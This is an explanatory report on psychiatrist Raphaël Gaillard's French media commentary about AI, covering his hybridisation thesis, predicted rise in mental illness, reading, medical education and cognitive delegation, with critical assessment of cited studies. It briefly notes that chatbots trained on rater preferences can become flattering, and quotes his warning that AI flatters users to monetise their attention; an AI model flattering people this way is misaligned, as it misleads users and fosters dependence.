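# Raphaël Gaillard's French media commentary on artificial intelligence

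## Who Raphaël Gaillard is and where he has spoken about AI

Raphaël Gaillard (born in Paris in 1976) is a French psychiatrist and neuroscientist who comments regularly on how artificial intelligence affects the human mind. He heads a university psychiatry department at Sainte-Anne hospital in Paris and has written two books for general readers: *Un coup de hache dans la tête* (2022), on madness and creativity, and *L'Homme augmenté* (2024), on joining brains and machines. The Académie française, which compiles France's best-known official dictionary, elected him on 25 April 2024. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, he was then its youngest member. In 2026 he co-chaired a state commission on the risks of generative AI.

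His commentary mixes clinical observation, neuroscience, literary history and forecasts about technology, and his training does not support all of these equally.

### Training and research

The fullest account of his career is *Réponse de M. Pascal Ory au discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard*, the speech with which the historian Pascal Ory welcomed him into the Académie in May 2025. Such speeches are meant to praise, but most of the facts in this one are easy to check. Gaillard entered the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective schools, through a competition in biology and chemistry that offered four places, and there he moved towards cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brain activity gives rise to perception, memory and thought. He began his hospital training in 2000 with infectious diseases, intensive care and the emergency ambulance service, and settled on psychiatry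 two years later. Lionel Naccache, a neurologist who studies consciousness, supervised his medical thesis and the neuroscience doctorate he completed in 2007.

Some of Gaillard's early research bears directly on what he later said about reading. Ory cites work from 2006 in which Gaillard showed that a region of the left occipito-temporal cortex, roughly behind the left ear, plays a causal role in recognising written words. The region decodes a string of letters in a few hundred milliseconds. Gaillard also helped show that a word's meaning can alter activity in the brain's emotional regions even when the reader is not conscious of the word. This research gives him first-hand knowledge of how the brain reads, but it falls well short of showing that readers will cope better with AI.

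Gaillard later studied belief, directing a study of ketamine with Valentin Wyart of the École normale supérieure. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that temporarily blocks communication between certain neurons. According to Ory's summary, it led people to adopt beliefs and favour information that confirmed them. This is relevant to worries about machines that agree with their users, but the experiment changed people's brain chemistry and involved no chatbot.

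Gaillard has been a university professor and hospital practitioner since 2012. His department has 190 beds, treats about 12,000 patients a year and carries out some 120,000 medical acts. He also co-edits the psychiatric journal *L'Encéphale* and chairs the scientific committee of its annual congress, which draws around 4,000 French-speaking psychiatrists. Ory counts 113 articles in international peer-reviewed journals and about fifty in French ones, and names experimental psychology, brain imaging and psychopharmacology as his fields. Gaillard is a specialist in mental illness, so he speaks as an informed outsider when he predicts where AI is going.

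Membership of the Académie does not change this. Ory told him that the Académie was receiving him because he was a doctor who could write, not because he ran a department at Sainte-Anne. Gaillard told Le Quotidien du Médecin that his election perhaps reflected a growing awareness of what neuroscience and AI mean for human beings. His reception speech, *Discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard* (2025), was about the former president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing rather than neuroscience or AI, because custom requires a new member to praise the previous holder of the seat.

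Psychoanalysis was also part of his upbringing. His father, Christian Gaillard, was president of the international association of Jungian analysts, and his parents translated several volumes of Jung together. Raphaël Gaillard chose a psychiatry based on neuroscience, but he still holds that patients' stories are its raw material, and he uses psychoanalytic terms to describe how people become attached to chatbots.

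### The two books

*Un coup de hache dans la tête* contains an idea that Gaillard later applied to AI. Drawing on large Nordic studies, he argued that madness and creativity are distinct but related, almost like members of a family. He also wrote that distant neurons exchange more information in the human brain than in a monkey's, but less reliably. On this view, the power of the human mind and its tendency to break down have a common source.

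Futuribles' *L'Homme augmenté* (2024), a review in a French journal of futures studies, outlines the second book. Gaillard begins, in the longest of three parts, with what technology can do for the brain: implants that restore movement, speech or memory after damage to the nervous system, stimulation that strengthens memories or helps people forget painful ones, stimulants from coffee to Ritalin, psychedelics for deep depression, and better sleep. He then turns to the risks. Brain implants will be too expensive for most people, a bankrupt manufacturer would leave its customers with equipment that nobody maintains, and he foresees an epidemic of mental disorders among those who cannot cope with their new abilities. The last part is about reducing these harms. Gaillard proposes that writing and reading were humanity's first great union with a technology and remain the best preparation for the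 next. Ory places this "central hypothesis" around page 245 of a book of some 350 pages.

A French defence ministry library's catalogue entry for Gaillard's *L'homme augmenté* (2024) includes a summary that reads like publisher's copy. It presents AI as an intelligence "born by imitating our brain" that has every reason to join with ours. Sorbonne Université's *The augmented man* (2025) uses the same lines, in English, to advertise a public lecture in January 2025. These lines give a fair idea of how others promoted his ideas but are a poor guide to his own wording.

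### The technical terms

Gaillard uses the word hybridisation broadly, for the joining of human intelligence with a technology. In *Moins on est connectés après l’avoir été, mieux on se sent…*, an interview with Cathy Premer for a magazine in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, he distinguished a strong form, which requires brain implants, from a weak form that people already have with their phones. Any test of his forecasts depends on which form he means, because the weak form already applies to nearly everyone who owns a smartphone and the strong form only to a small number of patients.

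The strong form depends on brain-machine interfaces, devices that read or stimulate brain activity and link it to a computer or a prosthesis. In a device that reads brain activity, electrodes record the electrical activity of neurons while the user tries to perform an action, such as moving a hand or writing a letter. A program learns which patterns correspond to which intentions, then turns new patterns into cursor movements or words on a screen. Gaillard's example is a person with tetraplegia who writes by thought. A device that stimulates sends current into nervous tissue. His example is restored hearing in deaf people, although the usual device for that purpose, the cochlear implant, stimulates the auditory nerve in the inner ear, not the brain.

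Both examples are repair, which restores a patient's lost function, whereas augmentation raises a healthy person's abilities. The same hardware or drug may serve both purposes. Ritalin, for example, treats attention disorders in some people, while others use it as a study aid. Gaillard stresses this continuity and told Premer that the same technology can do both. He is more cautious in *L'Homme augmenté*, since an implant affects only part of the brain and, as Futuribles reports, would give a healthy person only a narrow gain.

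Other French writers have distinguished more firmly between repair and augmentation, or at least examined the distinction closely. Fourneret, Hébert and Yvert, in *Les neuroprothèses pour l'humain*, place brain implants between therapy and augmentation. The deputy Patrick Hetzel concluded in a parliamentary report on neurotechnology that such devices should first and foremost heal and repair. In *L'humain augmenté*, an article for the magazine of the medical research institute Inserm, Mia Rozenbaum (2024) contrasts the first implant by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, a repair for a quadriplegic patient, with Musk's talk of boosting memory and even downloading thought, which she calls a fantasy.

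Weak hybridisation increasingly means the use of AI, and here the basic component is the artificial neural network, a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds the results and passes on

f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is one more adjustable number and f a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. To train the network, a program compares its output with the desired one, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and repeats the procedure over a vast number of examples. Gaillard calls the units "formal neurons", a traditional French term. They took their inspiration from brain cells but do nothing except arithmetic.

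Generative AI uses such networks to produce text, images or sound after training on large collections of examples. A chatbot such as ChatGPT calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for fragments of words), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers also train these systems to give answers that human raters prefer, which makes the answers more helpful but can also make them flattering.

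Word-by-word prediction also explains a good part of their errors, since a probable sentence isn't necessarily true. Gaillard's explanation is more clinical. Futuribles reports that he compares the absurd answers of generative AI to the hallucinations of schizophrenia and attributes them to a split between thought and feeling, because AI has a kind of thought but no feeling. The comparison is striking, but it adds little to the explanation based on probabilities.

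### The record of his commentary

Gaillard was probably writing about these matters several years before ChatGPT. An opinion piece in Le Quotidien du Médecin discusses Neuralink and predicts that augmentation will bring an unprecedented rise in mental illness. It has two authors, a philosopher and a professor of psychiatry who heads a department at Sainte-Anne. The professor's post matches Gaillard's, and Gaillard repeated the piece's remark that the brain sometimes cannot bear itself almost word for word when the same newspaper interviewed him after his election. The piece very likely dates from 2017 to 2019, because it cites research from 2017 and places the professor at Université Paris Descartes, which merged into a larger university at the start of 2020.

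This report draws on a 2025 *Le Monde* interview with Gaillard only as quoted in Benoît Labourdette's *Artificial Intelligence as confidant*. In the quotation, Gaillard compares the bond between a person and a chatbot to the bond between patient and therapist. Labourdette quotes him while arguing that critics of chatbots idealise human relationships, so his selection may reflect that argument.

Gaillard's most recent remarks, made to the news agency AFP, date from 10 November 2026. The Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) announced that the commission's report would be handed to President Macron that day. In Switzerland, Blick published the AFP dispatch as *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026). The remarks it quotes are Gaillard's own, whereas the report is the collective work of nine members,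 including specialists in law, economics and computer science, according to the Élysée's published list.

| Date | Outlet or venue | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2017–2019 | Le Quotidien du Médecin | Co-signed opinion piece, probably his | Neuralink, and mental illness as the price of augmentation |
| After 25 April 2024 | Le Quotidien du Médecin | Interview | Hybridisation, reading, empathy and the training of doctors |
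| 9 January 2025 | Sorbonne Université, Paris | Public lecture (announcement) | Confrontation or hybridisation between humans and machines |
| Winter 2024–25 at the earliest | *Crans-Montana Life* | Interview with Premer | Strong and weak hybridisation, young people's mental health, AI and schoolwork |
| 2025 | *Le Monde* | Interview, quoted by Labourdette | The bond between users and chatbots |
| 10 November 2026 | AFP, in Blick | Remarks as commission co-chair | Lost skills, misinformation and emotional dependence |

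This list is a minimum. It contains no broadcasts and nothing from *Le Figaro*, *Le Point*, France Inter or France Culture, where he may well have spoken too. Even so, it shows that by 2026 Gaillard's emphasis had moved from implants, which hardly any of his readers would ever have, to chatbots, which more than half of the French population uses, according to the commission's report.

Gaillard repeatedly makes four claims in this commentary. He says people will merge with AI more than they will compete with it. He argues that this merger will cause more mental illness, because the brain's power already makes it prone to mental disorders. In his view, reading prepares people for the merger, since it was the first technology to put other people's knowledge into their heads. He also says chatbots weaken the abilities people hand over to them and encourage emotional dependence.

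## Merging with machines and the cost in mental illness

Gaillard's forecast of a merger with AI follows from his general view of technology. He told Premer that people change themselves whenever they invent something, and gave the wheel as an example. Hybridisation in this sense is as old as tools, and his weak and strong forms differ in how closely the tool joins the brain. According to the publicity for his 2025 lecture at Sorbonne Université, the weak form will gradually give way to the strong, as people use AI everywhere and all the time, like smartphones, and may eventually incorporate it.

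The word "hybridisation" was already current in French debate. In 2017 Miguel Benasayag, in *Le vivant est irréductible*, described a world in which parts of machines and parts of brains produce things together. He said that the brain regions taxi drivers use for navigation waste away when drivers rely on GPS, and that children with a calculator to hand do not build the brain circuits they would have developed by learning arithmetic. Benasayag was therefore concerned with lost abilities, whereas Gaillard's original warning was about illness.

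### Gaillard and Musk

Elon Musk's case for Neuralink, as Futuribles summarises it, is that a brain-machine interface is the only way for people to avoid domination by machines. The argument assumes that AI will overtake unaided human beings and that people who add machine intelligence to their own can keep up. The French doctor and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre popularised a similar argument in France with *La Guerre des intelligences* (2017).

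Gaillard accepts that people will merge with machines but gives little importance to competition between them. He told Premer that one can imagine humans competing with technology, but that essentially they hybridise with it and become something new, which "will not always be for the better". A neater version, that the challenge is to succeed in this hybridisation and not to compete with AI, comes from the publicity, but it fits what he says himself.

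Musk's merger would therefore succeed by his own standard if augmented people kept up with machines, but Gaillard could still consider it a failure if too many people had fallen ill. Another difficulty for Musk's argument is that an implant can speed up the exchange between brain and computer, but the brain stays much the same while the computer keeps improving. More and more of their combined ability would then come from the computer, and it is hard to see in what sense the person would be keeping up. Gaillard doesn't dismiss Musk altogether. According to Futuribles, he expects some people to reach new heights through hybridisation, while those who cannot cope become "zombies".

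### Does AI resemble the brain enough to join it?

According to the publicity, the merger should go well because AI was "born by imitating our brain", but that resemblance doesn't by itself show that the two would fit together.

The philosopher Anne Alombert objects to the resemblance itself, though she does not discuss Gaillard. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, an essay published by La Vie des idées in February 2025, she criticizes the habit of describing software in words that belong to persons, drawing on two French philosophers of science and technology. Gilbert Simondon complained in 1958 that people imagined machines as doubles of themselves, each with a soul and a separate existence. In a 1980 lecture, Georges Canguilhem listed "artificial brain" among the expressions he considered improper. He said scientists had used the brain as a model for legitimate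 research, and advertisers had then turned the model into a slogan that hid the people making the decisions. Alombert sees today's language models as an industrial system of automatic writing, and would rather ask how they will affect our brains than call them brains.

Her objection is right as a criticism of the publicity. Artificial neurons resemble real ones only in limited ways. A language model learns from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and most neuroscientists doubt that the brain corrects its errors by the method engineers use to train networks. Gaillard himself points to another difference in a line quoted by Ory, where he writes that the problem with AI is the absence of a body, not of a soul.

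The best reply on Gaillard's behalf starts from Canguilhem's concession that the comparison can be useful in research, as it has been. Neuroscientists have found that the internal activity of networks trained on images or text partly predicts activity in the corresponding brain areas. Futuribles takes another example from Gaillard's book. A network that learns several tasks may abruptly lose the ability to do the earlier ones, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Periods of rest help to prevent it, which invites comparison with sleep.

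But two things can't necessarily be joined just because they closely resemble each other. Two human brains are far more alike than a brain and a computer, yet nobody knows how to connect them so that they think together. A cochlear implant works well even though it is nothing like a brain. Brain-machine interfaces succeed because engineers fit a program to one patient's recordings and the patient's brain adapts to the device, or "assimilates" it, the word used in Futuribles. Gaillard could drop the premise about imitation without weakening his forecast.

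### The opinion piece and the brain-scan study

Gaillard had already given his psychiatric warning in the early opinion piece in *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, "Hybrider humains et machines, une chimère ?". The philosopher who co-signed it advised the editors of *Le Débat*, an intellectual review published by Gallimard. The piece most likely dates from late 2017 or 2018, because it mentions a brain-scan study as very recent. Carnegie Mellon University announced that study on 30 October 2017, in Rea's *CMU, Pitt Brain Imaging Science Identifies Individuals With Suicidal Thoughts* (2017).

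The two authors used the study to argue that AI would transform psychiatry like the rest of medicine, even though psychiatry depends so much on the bond between doctor and patient. They wrote that an algorithm had distinguished, with 94% success, patients who had attempted suicide from those who had not. They reported the figure correctly, but it was based on only 17 people.

Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon and his colleagues had recruited 17 young adults with suicidal thoughts and 17 without. Each lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, and thought for three seconds about each of 30 words, including "death", "carefree" and "praise". The team searched for the words and brain locations that best separated the two groups. It then trained a program on 33 participants, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each participant. The program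 was right 91% of the time. A second program, trained to separate the nine suicidal participants who had made an attempt from the eight who had not, classified 16 of the 17 correctly, which gives the 94% figure. Even if the method had been sound, that result would have been compatible with a true accuracy of about 71%.

The method was not sound. In 2020 Timothy Verstynen, a psychologist at the same university, tried to reproduce the result for a data science course and failed. He suspected that information about the people in the test had leaked into the team's choice of which words and locations the program would use. With so few participants and so many possible combinations of words and locations, some combinations will separate the groups by luck. Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) reported on 6 April that the team had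 withdrawn the paper, conceding that it had tuned its program to that particular dataset and so overestimated the accuracy. The journal's formal record is Just, Pan and colleagues' *Retraction Note* (2023).

Just, Mason and colleagues tried again with a larger group in *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (2026). According to Dolan's *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (2026), the program distinguished 89 young adults with suicidal thoughts from 65 healthy ones with 57 to 61% accuracy, too low for diagnosis. The researchers had also excluded 77 people whose minds wandered in the scanner. The study did not repeat the comparison between people who had and had not attempted suicide, so it provides no support for the 94% figure.

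Gaillard and his co-author could not have foreseen the retraction, but they could have seen that the sample was tiny. Their prediction about mental illness does not depend on the study.

### The argument for more mental illness

That prediction, as the opinion piece sets it out, has four steps:

1. The human brain can represent things that are absent. People can turn an object over in their minds without having it in front of them.
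2. Delusions and hallucinations are the price of this power. If the representations drift a little, the person can no longer tell them from the reality that others share.
3. Augmentation will increase the power of the brain.
4. The price will therefore rise too, and mental illness will increase as never before.

The two authors predicted that augmentation would divide humanity between people who could bear it and people who could not. They thought this division would be far larger than the one other commentators feared, which was based on who could afford augmentation. Gaillard still held this view after his election to the Académie. In his interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he described mental disorders as "bugs" that come with the brain's complexity and predicted that technological augmentation would increase the number of new cases.

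People can hallucinate only if they can represent what is absent, but being better at this doesn't necessarily make them more likely to become ill. Similarly, an animal needs legs to break one, but strong legs don't break more often than weak ones. If risk did rise with mental power, clever people should develop schizophrenia more often than others. But research on Swedish military conscripts found that those with low test scores in youth had a higher risk later. Gaillard could answer that he is comparing humans with other species, not with each other, but he would then need a further argument to get from the evolution of a species to the effects of a device on one person.

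### Is illness the price of a powerful brain?

Evolutionary theory offers two main explanations for why psychosis, the loss of contact with reality found in schizophrenia and some other disorders, has not died out. The first is a trade-off, in which genetic variants that raise the risk of psychosis might survive because they benefit carriers who stay well. This is close to Gaillard's view and fits the kinship between madness and creativity that he describes in his first book. But showing that healthy relatives of people with schizophrenia are creative is not enough to support this explanation. People with schizophrenia have fewer children than average, so those relatives would need to have had more surviving children to make up the loss.

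The other explanation, mutation-selection balance, needs no advantage at all. Copying errors keep adding harmful variants to the population, and selection removes them only slowly. If a variant arises by mutation at a rate μ in each generation, and each carrier has on average a fraction s fewer children, it settles at a frequency of roughly

μ / s.

With a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and a 1% reduction in reproductive success, about one copy of the gene in a thousand would carry the variant. Thousands of genes help build the brain, so everyone inherits some faults, and an unlucky few inherit many or a severe one. Geneticists have found rare mutations that sharply raise the risk of schizophrenia, which fits this account. They have also found many common variants with tiny effects, but these don't show whether the account is right.

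Gaillard's talk of bugs fits the mutation account better than the trade-off account. A complicated brain has more places for things to go wrong, so he may be right that complexity makes mental illness more likely. In both accounts, however, the vulnerability comes from inherited genes and the way they build a brain. An implant or a phone adds no genes, so even if Gaillard is entirely right about the evolution of psychosis, his prediction about technology remains unproved.

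### Is mental illness already rising?

The opinion piece presents an ever-higher rate of mental illness as a harm that humanity already suffers in exchange for its brain. Gaillard's later figures make this hard to maintain. He told Premer that schizophrenia affects 1% of the population and bipolar disorder 2%, and that one person in five will have a depression in their lifetime. He said that anxiety and depression had increased over the past twenty years, and had doubled in ten years among people aged 12 to 25. He reported no rise in schizophrenia, the illness that best fits an argument about hallucinations and delusions.

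He also said in that interview that the human brain has changed little since people lived as hunter-gatherers. If so, its power cannot explain an increase that began twenty years ago. Gaillard explained the increase there by a flood of information for which evolution did not prepare the brain. This is more plausible than the original idea, but it is a different one, because it attributes the increase to the brain's surroundings and not to its ability to represent the world.

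Gaillard thought better measurement might account for part of the increase in mental illness, but not all of it, and he named other possible causes, including ultra-processed food and fear of climate change and war. As evidence for the effect of technology, he cited a strong correlation in Spain between the spread of fast fibre-optic connections across regions and worsening mental health among the young. Teenagers do not decide when their region gets fibre, so this is more informative than comparing heavy and light users, though regions may differ in other ways. At most, the correlation supports a warning about life online, where phones and social media distract people at least as much as they augment them.

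### What implants can tell us

The strong form of hybridisation would be a better test, since an implant acts directly on the brain. Doctors have the longest experience with deep brain stimulation, which sends current through electrodes to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Some patients have become manic, impulsive or depressed after treatment, and doctors can often help by adjusting the current or the medication. Implants can therefore cause psychiatric harm, but this harm comes from disturbing circuits involved in mood, and the implants treat a disease rather than make the mind more powerful.

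Gaillard's prediction has not been tested in its original form. Implants that let paralysed people type or move a cursor have had few users, nearly all of them seriously ill or disabled. For a disorder that affects 1% of people over a lifetime, researchers would have to follow thousands of users for years to detect even a doubling of the risk. They would also have to study healthy volunteers to learn anything about augmentation.

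According to Futuribles, *L'Homme augmenté* gives a second argument for the same conclusion. Gaillard describes psychiatric disorders as imbalances between reason and emotion, and he observes that an implant improves one function and leaves the others unchanged. An artificial retina, for instance, would sharpen sight but not hearing. This hypothesis is more specific than the claim that greater power brings harm, and doctors could look for such imbalances in their current patients. But it does not yet give any reason to expect an epidemic, because implants that few people can afford cannot make a large part of humanity ill. An epidemic would have to come from the weak form of hybridisation, such as phone use, which reaches almost everyone, but a phone affects the brain much less than his argument requires.

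### Writing as a counterexample

Gaillard calls writing an earlier hybridisation, and he told Le Quotidien du Médecin that it had revolutionised our intellectual abilities by giving each person the knowledge of all the others. By his own rule, augmentation on such a vast scale should have produced a great deal of mental illness, yet he judges writing "une grande réussite" (a great success).

Gaillard acknowledges that reading can do harm, but his examples are characters in novels. Emma Bovary dreams her life as a romance and kills herself, and Don Quixote reads so many tales of chivalry that he attacks windmills. Both suffer from what the opinion piece describes, representations detached from reality. Nobody has figures for psychosis before and after the invention of writing, and Gaillard's remark to Premer that mental disorders seem to have existed always and among all peoples does not suggest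 that literacy made them more common.

Alombert's essay suggests a way to keep part of the rule. She goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king warns that people who rely on written texts will stop exercising their memories. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, a word for both remedy and poison, and Alombert concludes that every augmentation also diminishes something. This loss need not be an illness. Writing may have weakened memory without harming sanity, much as Benasayag's calculator weakens arithmetic skills.

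Gaillard could also say that writing did little harm because it spread over thousands of years, takes a child years to learn, and stops acting on readers when they close the book. A permanent implant has none of these safeguards. This seems to be his best defence, but it changes the prediction, because the danger would then depend on how fast a technology arrives and how much control its users keep. A powerful technology that people adopted slowly and could switch off might cause no rise in mental illness.

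## Reading, education and the delegation of thinking

Gaillard forecasts more mental illness, but he also offers the reassurance that humanity has already been through something similar to its coming union with technology. He described this earlier change to Le Quotidien du Médecin as a movement in two directions. People who write deposit their knowledge outside themselves, which makes the book "the first external hard drive". People who read take that knowledge back in and hybridise with it. Reading matters more here, since a full library doesn't help someone who never opens a book. He suggested that if the union with technology echoes this earlier one, the first may prepare us for the second. This is still only a hypothesis, and he called it "l'hypothèse que j'avance" (the hypothesis I am putting forward).

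"Prepares" could mean that humanity coped with writing and so can probably cope with AI, which is an argument from a single precedent. It could also mean that people who have read a great deal will handle AI better than those who have not. This second claim is more useful because schools could act on it. Researchers could test it by checking whether, among people of similar schooling and income, keen readers catch more of a chatbot's mistakes. Gaillard offered no such comparison in the interview.

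The idea is still plausible. Readers have knowledge they can check an answer against and practice in following a long argument. But reading also teaches people to trust fluent prose, which chatbots can produce in any quantity.

*GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* comes fairly close to the question. Some future chemistry teachers prepared for class by reading and others by using generative AI. The readers then designed better lessons, but the AI group finished with a better attitude to learning. The study was a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment. It also compared reading with using AI, whereas Gaillard's hypothesis concerns what happens when readers use AI.

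Anne Alombert, the philosopher who objected to talk of artificial brains, raises a different difficulty in La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). She argues that digital technologies have replaced alphabetic writing as the main way of recording things, so nobody can take the habits of reading and writing for granted any more. If she is right, AI is arriving just as the habits that prepare people for it are weakening. Gaillard would probably agree, but his reassurance would then apply only to people who still read.

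### ChatGPT as a reader

Gaillard's second argument is based on AI itself. He told the newspaper that AI became intelligent when a network of formal neurons was combined with reading. ChatGPT read millions of pages, when it could have looked at millions of images instead. He called this the most powerful demonstration so far of what reading does to a brain, and said it produced the "well-made rather than well-filled" head that Montaigne wanted.

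He is right about the importance of text, but "millions of pages" is far too low. In a slide presentation on models of this kind, the computer scientist Thomas Schiex puts the training data at more than 45 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A person reading 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need 450,000 years to read it. The data would fill roughly a hundred billion pages.

The model in Schiex's example predicts each next token from a vocabulary of 100,277, and the training program usually applies a penalty of

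−log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The cheapest way to reduce the penalty over trillions of tokens is to pick up whatever makes text predictable, including grammar, facts and the usual steps of an argument. The weights cannot hold all that text word for word, so the model has to compress it. This fits Gaillard's remark that intelligence emerges in a network when texts have passed through it, whether or not the network stores them.

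The contrast with images was already out of date when he drew it. According to a presentation from the Université de Lille, GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, could analyse images as well as text. The training text was also less literary than the mention of Montaigne suggests, since Schiex lists Reddit, other forums and the programming site GitHub alongside books. Developers later also had models attempt mathematical and programming problems and reinforced the successful attempts, which is closer to doing exercises than to reading.

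The larger problem is generalising from machines to people. A network starts with random weights and gets all its abilities from training, whereas a child can already talk, recognise faces and guess what other people want before learning to read. We therefore can't infer how much reading adds to a working brain from the effect of text on an untrained network. No one could read 450,000 years' worth of text, so human intelligence can't depend on reading that much. Models trained on the most text also still invent facts, so reading on this scale does not guarantee good judgement.

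### What reading does to the brain

Studies of human brains are better evidence, and Gaillard led one of the best known, *Direct Intracranial, fMRI, and Lesion Evidence* (*Neuron*, 2006). He and his colleagues followed a single patient before and after brain surgery for seizures. Before the operation, the patient read normally. Functional MRI showed the usual pattern of areas that respond to words, faces, houses and tools, and electrodes inside the skull recorded a rapid response to words, even those shown too briefly for the patient to notice.

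The surgeons then removed a small piece of the cortex that had responded to words. According to *Recognizing Words and Reading Sentences with Microsecond Flash Displays*, the patient could afterwards read only slowly, letter by letter, but recognised objects and faces as before. The operation showed that fluent reading depended on this area, whereas a scan alone would have shown only that it was active during reading. One patient is a small sample, but other patients with damage there read in the same way. Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, also describe a case in which electrical stimulation of this part of the brain took away the ability to read.

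Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved a dedicated system for it. To read, the brain has to repurpose circuits that did something else. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues studied what this changes by scanning the brains of 63 adults as they listened to speech and looked at writing, faces, houses, tools and chequered patterns. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 had learned as children.

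In the people who could read, writing produced a stronger response in the left fusiform region, which includes the area from Gaillard's study. Their visual cortex responded more strongly in general, including the first area that receives signals from the eyes, and so did a region that processes speech sounds. Hearing a word could also activate its spelling. The team looked for losses too and found a small one, as written words competed with faces for space in the fusiform region. *How reading rewires the brain* (Bownds, 2010) reproduces the abstract, which adds that most of these changes occurred even in people who learned to read as adults.

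People who never learned to read differ from those who did in more than literacy, and a single scan cannot separate all the causes of the differences between their brains. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) partly addressed this problem in *The emergence of the visual word form* by scanning the same ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school, as the word area appeared.

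These studies give Gaillard's "hybridisation" a physical meaning. Learning to use a technology reorganises the brain, and can do so at 40 as well as at six. But the changes seen in the scans involve seeing and hearing words, not judging what a chatbot writes.

### Medical training

Gaillard draws his practical advice mostly from medicine, which he teaches. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that doctors will use AI every day but first need enough medical knowledge of their own to find their way. AI, he pointed out, is also trained before it is used. Doctors will remember some of what they learn for life and forget some of it, and he thinks even the forgotten part leaves a useful trace.

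Students also have to learn which facts matter most. Gaillard gives the example of chest pain. A student can correctly tick both a heart attack and a strained muscle as possible causes without showing that they know which to rule out first. Gaillard therefore wants to end the dominance of multiple-choice exams, which he blames on convenience and a shortage of money. He would instead have students organise an answer in successive steps.

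He also wants them to relearn how to write case notes, which record a patient's history and examination and which the French call an *observation*. Writing these notes forces doctors to organize their knowledge. Hospitals' AI systems will also work from them, so poor notes will limit what the systems can do. Literature, or even a well-plotted television series, would train students to follow a patient's story. Medical schools have begun to teach this skill as "narrative medicine". Gaillard approves, but also sees it as a sign of a fiasco, because the schools had selected students who lacked the skill.

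Gaillard is not hostile to technology. He is delighted that second-year students can now hear every abnormal heart sound in a few clicks, instead of crowding round a bed fifteen at a time. But the old ward round also connected the sound to a patient. He even thinks conversations with ChatGPT could help students learn to build a patient's story, provided they can already build one themselves.

His attack on multiple-choice exams goes too far. A good multiple-choice question can describe a patient and ask what to do first, which tests the ranking he wants. Psychologists have also often found that answering test questions helps people remember. He also dismissed the alternative, new practical exams in which students work through simulated clinical situations, as over-complicated and probably unfair, and suspected, "at the risk of being a bit old school", that the traditional methods were right.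 Long written answers make students organise their thoughts, but a chatbot can write them, so students now need to write them under supervision.

His order, knowledge first and AI afterwards, is also too strict if it keeps AI out of learning. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of the training of ear, nose and throat doctors, describes an experiment in which an AI system adjusted the teaching to each trainee's level. Those trainees gained more core clinical knowledge than those taught traditionally.

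### The warning of 2026

By November 2026 Gaillard's main worry was that people would stop learning at all. He told AFP, in the dispatch that Blick published, that the first issue was "affaiblissement cognitif" (cognitive weakening). People delegate skills to AI because it is attractive, he argued, and so do not acquire them. He said this was a problem for the young, but also for everyone else.

The reasoning holds when someone hands over the practice that would have taught them the skill, but not when a traveller who never meant to learn Hungarian uses a translation app. The wording fits adults badly because most of them acquired their skills long ago. They risk losing abilities through disuse, which needs separate evidence. The commission's report, published by the Élysée, makes finer distinctions than its co-chairman's remark. Its headings describe the risks of cognitive delegation as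 greater for minors, and the educational benefits as dependent on how developers design the tools and how people use them.

In September 2026, Jourdin's article *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), for the parliamentary channel Public Sénat, reported on a document from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) warning that students could get used to delegating the effort that learning requires. Atlantico's *Un nouveau rapport du MIT alerte sur les risques d’une « reddition cognitive »* (2026) replied that a weakening of intellectual abilities had not yet been proved.

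### Brain waves and practice sheets

A different MIT team had already tried to observe the weakening directly. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no tool. Each person wrote in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The language-model group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who stopped using the model still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not fully engaged.

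This resembles the effect Gaillard fears, but it is weak evidence for it. *Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a response to the MIT paper, calculates that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Stanković and colleagues could not tell how the MIT team had corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests, and they point out that weaker connectivity may reflect shifting attention or low motivation. People who used a search engine had also delegated part of the work, yet they quoted their essays as well as those who had no tool. People might also struggle to quote sentences simply because a machine wrote them, which would not imply a weaker brain.

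A school experiment in Turkey is more informative, because it measured what pupils could do afterwards. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) worked with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only the usual resources, such as the textbook.

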